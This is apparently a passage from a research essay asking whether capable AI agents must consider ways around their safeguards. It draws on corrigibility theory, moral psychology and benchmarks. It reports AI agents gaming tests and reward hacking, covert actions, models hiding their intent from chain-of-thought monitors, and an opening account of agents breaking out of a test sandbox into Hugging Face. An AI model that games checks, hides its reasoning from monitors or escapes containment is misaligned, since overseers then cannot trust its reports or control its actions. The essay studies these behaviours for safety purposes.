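An agent with nothing to gain from changing a safeguard may also have no reason to protect it. Suppose deleting the gate's settings file frees disk space worth 1 point. An agent that scores its plans as if the gate would stay on counts the extra point but ignores the damage to the gate, even if its ordinary model predicts that damage. The original dilemma about the agent's knowledge thus becomes one about its values.

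Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the same weakness in utility indifference, an earlier method that compensates an agent for being shut down. Such an agent need not preserve equipment that only matters during a shutdown, and it may build other agents that refuse to shut down. A later version, causal indifference, addresses these two problems by giving the agent a reason to prepare for every possible instruction, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt concluded that no existing algorithm made agents accept correction across all plausible toy examples.

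Farquhar and colleagues make a related point with a simple test. An agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point for taking a long one, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent that scores plans as if the person would stay put takes the long path. When the researchers made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident, then took the short path.

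An agent with this objective will therefore use a gap in its safeguards that it wouldn't create. If the gate is off for maintenance and designers hold it fixed in its current state, deploying an unreviewed change earns 10 points. They could instead choose a default in which the agent waits for maintenance to finish, but they would have to anticipate such outages.

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Scoring the system as if users' preferences were fixed slowed this change but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. A gate protected by its own permissions may be stable enough for this method, but a settings file in a shared folder probably isn't, so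 engineers would also need a check that recognizes accidental damage to the file.

All these results concern the objective that designers give an agent. If training produces an agent with a different aim, the diagram no longer describes what the agent stands to gain.

### What would settle the question

A capable agent that demonstrably knew its safeguards but did not search for ways to defeat them would show that the dilemma is avoidable. Researchers can test the agent's knowledge by asking it what would happen if the gate failed, or by extracting its predictions from its choices, as Richens and colleagues do. It is much harder to show that the agent does not search for ways to defeat its safeguards.

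Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a trained network, has so far been better at finding plans than at ruling them out. The researchers who found look-ahead in a chess network already knew the winning line, and in the 2025 study of verse, the rhyme narrowed the candidates to a few words. Nobody has a complete list of the ways around a real safeguard, so researchers can't look for each one. The chess network could also find a move internally and then play another, so an agent's failure to mention a bypass is weak evidence that it isn't considering one.

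A more convincing experiment would first instruct the agent to find a way around its gate, to confirm that the researchers' tools can detect such a search. The researchers would then give the agent ordinary release work and look for the same signals. They should also vary whether a bypass would help. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, already makes this kind of comparison. Its agents can read the official policy, along with logs and notes that reveal a shortcut. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it helps in only one of them. The benchmark records which route the agent takes. Comparing agents' internal activity in the same way could show whether an agent starts searching for a bypass when a safeguard obstructs its task.

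Some doubt would remain even if tests found no sign that the agent searches for ways around its safeguards. If the tools could detect every search and found none in 3,000 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If they detected only half of all searches, it could be as high as 0.2%, and even small rates add up over many tasks. Engineers could trust the result more if the agent's objective also gave it nothing to gain from a bypass, because they would then have a reason to expect the same behavior in tasks they hadn't tested.

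## Whether people leave immoral options out of consideration

People are general planners, and they know that they could lie, steal or jump a queue. If they usually plan without thinking of these options, a planner can know how to break a rule without looking for ways to break it. If they think of the options every time and reject them, that is evidence that a capable planner must consider ways around its safeguards. Psychologists can ask people what they thought about, which is easier than reading it from a neural network, though people don't always remember or admit it.

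### Calling an immoral act impossible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, looked for a default sense of what is possible that people use before they reflect. In one of their stories, as Phillips (2017) describes it, Josh is on his way to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants judged whether various acts were possible for him: hailing a taxi (ordinary), fixing the car by banging on it (improbable), teleporting (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transportation (immoral), and selling the car for a ride (irrational).

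The participants judged 144 possibilities of these kinds. Half of them had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half could take as long as they liked. Phillips's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, in TheScienceBreaker, reports that participants without a time limit rarely called the immoral and irrational acts impossible, but those with one did so almost 40% of the time. For ordinary acts, the time limit made no real difference.

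Fiery Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people want to be practical rather than perfectly accurate. He said they save effort by treating immoral or irrational acts as impossible, since they shouldn't do them anyway. But even with only 1.5 seconds to answer, people accepted these acts as possible more than 60% of the time, so they rule them out only partly by default.

*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later study from Phillips's laboratory, used 240 actions in 12 stories. In one story, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class, which includes a child with a nut allergy. Just before serving it, she realizes that it contains nuts. She could serve ice cream instead, or she could lie that the cake is nut-free. Each participant answered one of five moral questions about the actions, such as whether they were morally acceptable or whether Emily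 should do them. Some had to answer within 1.55 seconds, and the others had unlimited time.

For each action, the researchers calculated the share of people who said yes to each question, then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across actions. A correlation of 1 means that the answers to one question perfectly predict the answers to the other, and 0 means that they don't help. For immoral actions, the average correlation was 0.829 when people answered quickly and 0.226 when they answered slowly. People in a hurry seem to ask themselves one rough question, such as "is this a good thing to do?", and distinguish "acceptable" from "should be done" only when they have time.

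A separate group judged whether the same 240 actions were possible, and again called immoral actions impossible more often when they had to hurry. The results count against two other explanations the researchers considered. Random answers under time pressure should have lowered the correlations, but they rose. A greater tendency to say "no" should have made the physically impossible acts seem even less possible, but people called them possible slightly more often.

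Some of the gap between 0.829 and 0.226 may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. Many people with unlimited time answered within 1.55 seconds, and the researchers counted those answers as fast. The fast averages therefore include more answers and are less noisy, which tends to raise correlations. When the researchers left those answers out, the overall pattern was similar and the key results remained statistically significant.

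Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the original effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data. The effect depended on how immoral the act was. For example, they compared killing a person with torturing a child. They also tested whether the effect changes in war, when soldiers may kill combatants but not civilians. The war setting didn't change people's quick judgments in the way they expected. One possible reason is that these judgments come from what is acceptable in ordinary life and adapt poorly to special rules. If so, someone with good general habits might still consider a way around an unfamiliar safeguard, such as a company's review gate.

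In all of these studies, people judged what somebody else could do. According to Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips and Cushman suspect that people have two ways of thinking about possibilities, a morally limited one for their own actions and those of people close to them, and another for anticipating what people might do to them. Having both would be useful, since a shopkeeper has to think about theft to prevent it but doesn't need to consider stealing. But Josh and Emily are strangers to the participants, so the experiments don't test this explanation.

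### How a few options come to mind

In *How We Know What Not To Think* (2019), Phillips, Adam Morris and Cushman reviewed research on how people form a consideration set, the few possible actions they think about before choosing one. They concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, proposed that people choose actions in two steps. First, a few actions come to mind based on a rough value that people have stored for each action, which reflects how well it has worked in the past. Then people evaluate those few actions for the present situation and choose on that basis. The first step resembles the learned priors that guide AlphaZero's search, and the second resembles the search itself.

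In the formal model, the probability that action i comes to mind is proportional to its cached value V̂(i). For a single draw, this means

P(i) = V̂(i) / (V̂(1) + V̂(2) + … + V̂(N)).

Suppose a programmer has cached values of 6 for submitting a change for review, 3.9 for asking a colleague to hurry and 0.1 for switching off the review gate. She thinks first of submitting the change 60% of the time and of switching off the gate 1% of the time. If the reviewers are all on vacation, submitting is no use today, but its cached value is still 6. Both percentages therefore stay the same, even if switching off the gate is now the only way to release the change.

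Morris and colleagues ran simulations to find out when this method helps. In one, an agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in its present context took 1 unit, and carrying one out took 25. An agent could evaluate all 1,000 actions and act only once, or rely on cached values alone and act 41 times, though it often chose badly. When cached values were an imperfect guide to the present situation, the agents that earned the most evaluated between 2 and 12 actions before each choice.

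The team then ran nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat anything moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. Of the listed foods, 66% scored above the middle of the scale for how much people generally liked them, but only 49% scored above the middle for how well they suited the situation. Of the foods people chose, 85% suited the situation.

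In another experiment, people had to name the dinner they would least want. A food they liked came to mind for them over six times as often as a disliked food came to mind for people choosing their favorite dinner. So people can't simply reverse their habit of thinking of good options.

This mechanism could explain why people overlook immoral options, since lying and stealing have usually worked out badly for them or earned them disapproval. But the experiments used foods and the names of months, and some results with months make it less certain that the mechanism extends to immoral acts. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth, then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. Months with high values came to mind more often, although the points no longer mattered. However, the months with the lowest values also came up somewhat more often than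 this pattern predicted, and a shocking act might be memorable in the same way.

In the other result, the months lost points instead of gaining them, and participants showed no clear tendency to think of those that lost fewer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a tendency to think of good options may have canceled out a tendency to think of extreme ones, or that only gains affect what comes to mind. If immoral acts are like losses, cached value may do little to keep the worst ones out of mind.

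### When people look for bad options

Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, tested whether people always concentrate on good options. They showed participants a block puzzle with a gap and six pieces that might fill it. Larger pieces were worth more points, but only if they fitted, and participants had to rotate each piece in their minds to find out. Participants had five seconds, enough time to check about 2.7 pieces.

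The researchers then asked people to choose the better of two pieces, to find out which ones they had examined. Anyone who had already rotated both pieces should answer quickly. People took an average of 2.56 seconds to choose between two large pieces and 5.20 seconds for two small ones, so they had apparently spent their time on the large pieces. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the pieces with new ones before asking. People were then slower with the large pieces than with the small ones, so large pieces aren't easier to compare in themselves.

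In another version, four of the six pieces were small, and participants were told that one of these was a "snake" that would cost them 10 points. The researchers secretly gave half of the participants four snakes, so that they would find one immediately and could move on to the large pieces, and gave the other half none. When participants had to choose between the two large pieces, the group with snakes took 2.11 seconds and the group without took 2.89. The group without snakes had probably spent more of its five seconds searching for one.

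People can therefore think about low-value options when the problem rewards it. Ongchoco and colleagues modeled the best thinking strategy, and their model predicts when this is worthwhile. If people will be free to choose any of the six pieces, they should look for the best one. If they will instead have to choose between two pieces picked at random, and many pieces might be snakes, they should find out which pieces to avoid.

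This is good evidence against a fixed rule that bad options never receive attention, but weaker evidence that people will start to think of immoral acts when those acts would benefit them. The participants looked for the snake to avoid it, much as an agent might check whether deleting an old file would disable its review gate. They also had all six pieces in front of them and didn't have to come up with any.

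### Judging an act and thinking of it

Someone who calls an act impossible has already thought about it, if only because a researcher has just mentioned it. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. A person who idly imagines robbing a bank has represented the act but isn't treating it as an option. A person who considers visiting a museum tomorrow, not knowing that it will be closed, has an option that is impossible. Judgments of possibility are therefore an uncertain guide to what people consider.

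The experiments divide as follows.

| Research | What participants did | What it measures | Included immoral acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Cushman, Watkins and Brandt | Judged acts that the researchers described | Whether an act seems possible | Yes |
| *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* | Judged acts that the researchers described | Whether an act seems possible or permissible | Yes |
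| Morris and colleagues | Solved an open problem, then listed what had come to mind | Which options people think of | No |
| Ongchoco and colleagues | Examined pieces on a screen | Which visible options people examine | No |

None of these studies measured whether immoral acts come to mind while people are solving a problem of their own. The claim that they don't is inferred from two findings, that people in a hurry often treat immoral acts as impossible and that options that are generally good come to mind first. These findings make the claim plausible, but someone could think of sneaking onto a train, reject the idea within half a second and then call it impossible. That person would have filtered the option out, as agent A does with its bypasses, but would give the same answer as someone who never thought of it.

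### Leaving a thought out and pushing it away

A person can also avoid an option by trying not to think about it. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students kept thinking of the bear. When the researchers then asked them to think about it, they did so more often than students who had been free to think about it from the start.

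Wegner later explained this with two mental processes. One looks for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks for the unwanted thought and takes little effort. The checking process has to represent what it is checking for, so it keeps the unwanted thought easy to bring to mind. When people are tired or busy, the first process weakens while the second continues, and the thought comes back.

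Later experiments fully support only part of this account. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies. Suppressed thoughts rebounded after people stopped suppressing them, whether or not the people had been busy with something else. During suppression, the thoughts came up unusually often only if people also had another demanding task.

In the possibility experiments, by contrast, people excluded more immoral acts when they were in a hurry. If they had kept those acts out of mind through this kind of effort, a tight time limit should have made them exclude fewer. A time limit isn't quite the same as a second task, but this result suggests that the default exclusion of immoral acts doesn't depend on effortful suppression. It could still depend on a quick, automatic filter.

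The difference matters for how engineers might train an AI. The inhibition in Soares's laboratory story works like suppression, because it has to detect the beginnings of a forbidden thought to stop it. People who leave an option out by default don't need to detect anything. But if the option occurs to them later, or somebody suggests it, only their reasons for not wanting it can stop them from considering it.

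### Silenced reasons and unthinkable acts

Philosophers' accounts of good character differ on when in a decision a person excludes immoral options. The exclusion comes earliest in Williams's account, where certain acts would not even occur to the person.

John McDowell argued in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) that a virtuous person doesn't weigh the benefits of acting badly against the reasons for acting well. In his view, when such a person sees what a situation requires, the reasons for doing otherwise are "silenced", not outweighed. Someone who is tempted by those reasons but resists has self-control, which McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguishes from virtue.

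Agent C in the software example, which deducts points for any bypass, has something like self-control. It still counts what the bypass would gain, and it gives in when the bypass would save more points than the deduction. A virtuous agent in McDowell's sense wouldn't count those saved points as a reason to take the bypass, however busy the reviewers were. It might still know about the bypass and even think of it. McDowell's exclusion therefore applies when the agent evaluates a plan, and the agent could still propose a bypass.

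Williams objected to a different kind of thought in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might want the man to think that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams thought this would give the man "one thought too many". The man's first idea is already the right act, and Williams objects to his checking whether it is allowed. Acting without this check is a reasonable ideal for a marriage, but it is poor advice for engineers, who want an agent to check its plans because its first idea may be wrong.

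Harry Frankfurt used "unthinkable" for acts that people cannot bring themselves to do. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, he imagined a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't. She hasn't changed her mind about the arguments, and she may be glad to discover this limit in herself. The act is unthinkable in Frankfurt's sense even though she has considered it at length and decided to do it.

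These accounts describe ideals or particular characters, and aren't evidence of how often people live up to them. But they help clarify what people hope for when they want an AI to find bypassing a safeguard "unthinkable". An AI like the mother in Frankfurt's example would generate the bypass, evaluate it and prefer it, so its safety would depend entirely on the final refusal. An AI like McDowell's virtuous person could consider the bypass without finding any reason to take it. Only the person in Williams's earlier account comes close to never generating such an option.

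### How to tell filtering from non-generation

People usually think of only a few options, and they treat many immoral ones as unavailable unless they stop to reflect, even though they know how to lie and steal. This is enough to reject the strongest version of the claim that a general planner must consider every effective option.

But it doesn't take much to make people consider immoral options. With a little more time, they recognize nearly all of the immoral acts as possible, and a researcher's question is enough to make them consider an act that might not otherwise have occurred to them. Rewards can also draw their attention to options they would normally ignore, though nobody in these experiments was paid for immoral ideas. Companies want AI agents that deliberate for a long time, respond strongly to rewards and take suggestions from whatever they read, which are the conditions in which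 people are least likely to leave immoral options out.

To test whether people think of immoral options and reject them or never think of them at all, an experiment would have to let people come up with their own options. Researchers could ask participants to solve a problem like Emily's without listing any actions. In one version, a lie would be the best way to reach the goal, and in the other it would be useless. Afterwards, participants would report everything that had come to mind, as in the dinner experiment. Since some people would be ashamed to mention the lie, the researchers would also need a measure that doesn't rely on participants' honesty.

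The puzzle experiments suggest a test. After participants have worked on the problem, the researchers could show them the lie and measure how long they take to judge whether it would work. A control group would answer the same question without first trying to solve the problem. If people think of the lie and then reject it, those who worked on the problem should answer faster than the control group, even if they never reported the lie. If the lie never occurred to them, both groups should take about the same time. The researchers should also tell a third group to look for dishonest solutions, to check that the test can detect people who have considered one.

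This test would still miss a filter that discards the lie before the person works out whether it would succeed. To detect such a filter, the researchers could flash strings of letters on a screen and ask people whether each is a word. People who had briefly thought of lying should recognize "lie" a little faster than people who had read the same story only to memorize it. If neither test found any sign of the lie, even when lying was the best solution, that would be strong evidence that people had never thought of it.

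## Which plans language-model agents consider in experiments

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the plans a model generates might resemble the plans people make. If so, an agent with a software change to release would mostly propose submitting it for review, as programmers in its training text do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this influence may outlast later training. A model can write so many texts that one unlike anything it has learned is almost certain to be nonsense, and nonsense earns no reward. Further training therefore works mostly with answers the model already tends to give. A Go program has far fewer possible actions, so it can start from random play and discover strategies nobody taught it.

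Language models are trained on text in which people describe many things they wouldn't consider doing themselves. A programmer who would never think of switching off a review gate may have written an incident report about somebody who did. Training text also includes crime novels, security manuals and forum posts about cheating on tests. A model may therefore propose, if only rarely, actions that most people wouldn't consider.

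In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger cite a 2023 study by Poulsen and DeDeo for the claim that language models generate broader and qualitatively different sets of options than people do. In their own experiment, participants judged how much someone was to blame. Those who first considered options from a language model assigned more blame than those who came up with the options themselves. Kirfel and colleagues attribute this to differences in the kind of options. The model's additional options needn't have been immoral, since a list of better things the person could have done would also increase blame. Listing possibilities on request is also a different task from what an agent does when it tries to finish a job.

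Reinforcement learning on task success could move a model's proposals further from human ones, because it rewards any plan whose result passes the check, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Researchers disagree about how large this effect can be.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers was correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary performance, while a large k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

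In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. One experiment followed a model with 7 billion parameters through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
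| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

One model could solve 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning, it could solve 19, all of them among the original 23. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training a model on text from a stronger model did add new solutions.

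Their data contain a small exception, a coding problem that the trained model solved and the original model never did. It was one of 20 that the trained model solved in a stretch of about 50.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new solutions. Training typically draws about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success is probably somewhere near 1/8, and its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is

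1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.

More training on this problem can't raise that figure. It further concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can stop it from finding rarer solutions to other problems.

The researchers then tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A method they designed to favor such problems raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 competition, but the competition had only 30 problems, so this is a gain of three.

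A model may be able to solve a problem that it has failed 256 times. If its chance of success is one in a thousand per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore be ones the model could already produce, but too rarely to be observed. Chen and colleagues also used a single training set and models of about the same size.

The dispute has continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can expand what a model is able to do, while *AGPO* (2026) argues that it amplifies correct answers the model could already give. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both can happen in turn. Training first reinforces words that were already likely, which narrows the range of what the model produces. Once the probabilities of those words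 have settled, longer training may shift towards reinforcing words that were initially unlikely but lead to success.

### What this means for rare circumventions

If Yue and colleagues are right, a bypass that the original model never proposes would stay absent after training, and engineers could look for dangerous proposals by sampling from the original model. But training could make a rare bypass common. Chen and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem in each of about 20 passes, or about 1.2 million attempts in total. If every problem had offered a bypass that the model tried once in 100,000 attempts, it would have come up about 12 times even if rewards had never made it more likely.

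The risk of training a model to bypass its checks is greatest on hard problems. If seven honest attempts fail and an eighth passes by bypassing the check, training reinforces only the bypass. If every attempt fails, training can still make those answers less likely, and some of the alternatives may be bypasses. Methods that concentrate on unsolved problems could therefore help a model find both new solutions and new ways around its checks.

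The narrowing can also help. Training that rewards only reviewed releases should make bypasses rarer, just as training made some correct solutions to mathematics problems rarer, if the checker can distinguish an honest success from a dishonest one.

If reinforcement learning does add new solutions, the trained model may propose bypasses that no amount of sampling from the original model would reveal. For engineers, the two views differ little in practice, because a bypass with a probability of one in ten million would escape any feasible test of the original model and would look new if training made it common.

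### How often models take forbidden shortcuts

Shortcuts are hard to count in ordinary work because somebody has to decide whether each success was honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making coding tasks with no honest solution. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had taken a shortcut.

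The researchers tested eight models on 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems. Each task came in two versions, one with a single wrong expected result and one with tests that contradicted each other. On the software projects, GPT-5 took a shortcut in 76% of tasks with one wrong result and 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. On the shorter problems with one wrong result, it did so in 2.9%. More capable models generally took shortcuts more often, although newer Claude models did so less often than an older one.

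Instructions changed these rates greatly in some settings and little in others. All the figures below come from the versions with contradictory tests.

| Tasks | Model | Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | o3 | Stricter instructions | Over 85% | 33% |
| Software projects | GPT-5 | Stricter instructions | 66% | 54% |
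| Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | Stricter instructions | 55% | 50% |
| Software projects | GPT-5 | Option to stop and ask for a person | 54% | 9% |
| Software projects | o3 | Option to stop and ask for a person | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and forbade it to write code merely to pass the tests. Naming the shortcut could have prompted the model to consider it, as telling people not to think of a white bear makes them think of one, but the model still took the shortcut less often. The option to stop gave the agent another way to end a task it couldn't complete. On the software projects, this option reduced how often GPT-5 took the shortcut much more than stricter wording did. It also worked well for o3 but helped far less with Claude Opus 4.1.

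These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. They also include only the shortcuts that models took. A model that thinks of a shortcut and rejects it gets the same score as one that never thinks of it, just as agents A and B in the software example make the same choice.

METR measured reward hacking on solvable tasks in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 did it in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because models could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. An agent that can see the scoring rules can much more easily propose a way around them. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether this behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times, so being able to recognize the violation hadn't prevented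 it.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes a deliberate attempt to produce reward hacking. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacks, in its training documents or its prompt, then used reinforcement learning on real coding environments they knew to be vulnerable, and the model learned to hack them. Because the researchers had supplied the ideas, the experiment shows how strongly reward can amplify them, but not whether reward would have created them.

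The model also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in other tests, although nobody had rewarded it for either. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehavior, even though the model still learned to hack. But a habit of reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misbehavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o with this habit scored 0% on its main test of misalignment, although the GPT-4o version did show more internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona".

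### Shortcuts after honest attempts fail

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In a comparison of related models, this kind of training was associated with a much higher rate than the 0.6% baseline. That fits the view that training on success makes shortcuts more likely, though two related models may differ in other ways.

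Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses reward hacking only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, how rarely a model cheats on easy tasks is poor evidence of how often it will cheat on hard ones.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in repository-level coding. Models typically began with an honest attempt and searched for an existing answer only after it stalled. They rarely searched on easy problems, and more of them did so as problems got harder.

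Zhong and colleagues found, by contrast, that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. Both findings could hold if failure triggers the shortcut. On an impossible version of an easy task, a model's correct code soon fails the tests, leaving plenty of turns to try something else. On a hard task, the model may spend those turns trying to understand the software. Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models resubmit after a failed test raised the average rate of shortcuts from 33% to 38%.

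An agent that behaves this way resembles a person with good habits who starts to consider other options when the usual ones fail, rather than a planner that compares every route from the start.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The paper measures reward hacking as the gap between visible and hidden results. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap persisted and was larger for smaller models. However, an agent that simply writes fragile code would leave the same gap without having considered a shortcut.

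Planted shortcuts give clearer evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) presents a way to build a shortcut into a task so that a program can detect whether an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 coding tasks, with 2,225 recorded runs, and varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut. An agent told nothing about the shortcut has to come up with it, while an agent given a full description only has to decide whether to use it. Comparing these conditions can separate the failure of thinking of a shortcut from the failure of choosing to use it, whereas a single rate of shortcut use combines them.

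### Training models to reason from written rules

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to recall written rules and reason from them before acting. One rule forbids covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

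The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These large reductions on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the models learned more than a list of forbidden acts.

This training doesn't try to stop the model from considering circumvention. To check whether its plan would be covert, a model has to represent a covert plan, and it may already have proposed one. If it has, the rule works like agent A's filter. But the rule may instead guide the model towards open plans from the start, in which case the model may rarely have a covert plan to reject. The fall in covert actions is consistent with either explanation.

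Models may also have behaved better because they recognized the tests. The researchers found that models often wrote that they were being evaluated, and that this awareness reduced covert actions. The rate outside tests could therefore be higher than 0.4%. But recognizing a test doesn't always improve behavior. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that some models realized they were in an isolated benchmark and went on exploiting it. A model that recognizes a test may be careful because it expects an audience, or it may treat the test as a game with nothing real at stake.

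### What a chain of thought can show

Some of the evidence about what models consider comes from their chains of thought. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In these episodes, the model had clearly proposed the shortcut. The other 28% could come from unreflective habits or from reasoning that the model didn't write down.

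Even an explicit rationale can be hard to interpret. In one run described by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 justified violating the specification on the grounds that compatibility with older versions required it. A second model monitoring the run accepted this explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the first model had invented it or misunderstood the task. Their monitors detected 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects.

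Chains of thought are more informative about complicated reasoning. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to solve a problem. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough evidence for an automated monitor to detect this. If a bypass takes ten steps to work out, a chain of thought that never mentions it is therefore fairly good evidence that the model didn't plan it. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence for a simple bypass, such as relabeling a change as exempt, because a model could consider and reject it without writing anything.

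Training against bad reasoning can also stop a model from writing that reasoning down without stopping the behavior. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about reward hacks, and it learned to hide its intent and kept hacking.

### Counting proposals as well as choices

Researchers could settle much of this by applying the success-within-k test to bypasses and counting proposals separately from choices. They would plant a bypass in a realistic task and use one model at three stages: before reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning on task success, and after training on written rules. At each stage, the model would continue the same partial run 10,000 times. The researchers would sort the continuations into four groups:

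| | Bypass appears in the text | Bypass doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes it** | Proposed and chosen | Habit or unwritten reasoning |
| **Agent doesn't take it** | Proposed and rejected | Not proposed, or rejected silently |

A bypass that the model writes down once in a thousand continuations would appear about ten times in ten thousand. The researchers would start some of the partial runs at a point where the honest route is working and others just after it has failed. They would take the runs from real work so that models had less reason to suspect a test. To divide the last group, they would also need tools that detect a search inside the network.

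Current benchmarks mostly report the top row, but the bottom row matters more here. If more capable models took the bypass less often but proposed and rejected it more often, including when the honest route was working, that would support the view that capable planners have to consider ways around their safeguards. If both rates fell towards zero, even after honest attempts had failed, and the internal tools found no hidden search, that would be strong evidence that training can produce a capable agent that rarely considers such plans.

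## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about plans that were considered

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, acted against companies and people who had no part in the tests. Investigators could read what many of the agents had written while working. Those writings are closer to a record of the plans the agents considered than a benchmark score is. An agent that gets past a restriction may have searched for a way around it, found one by chance while doing its task, or never recognized the restriction as one. Only the first case is direct evidence that capable planners look for ways around their safeguards.

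### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The test measures how well a model can exploit a known weakness in a program. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag, and it may use only the weakness named in its instructions. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet.

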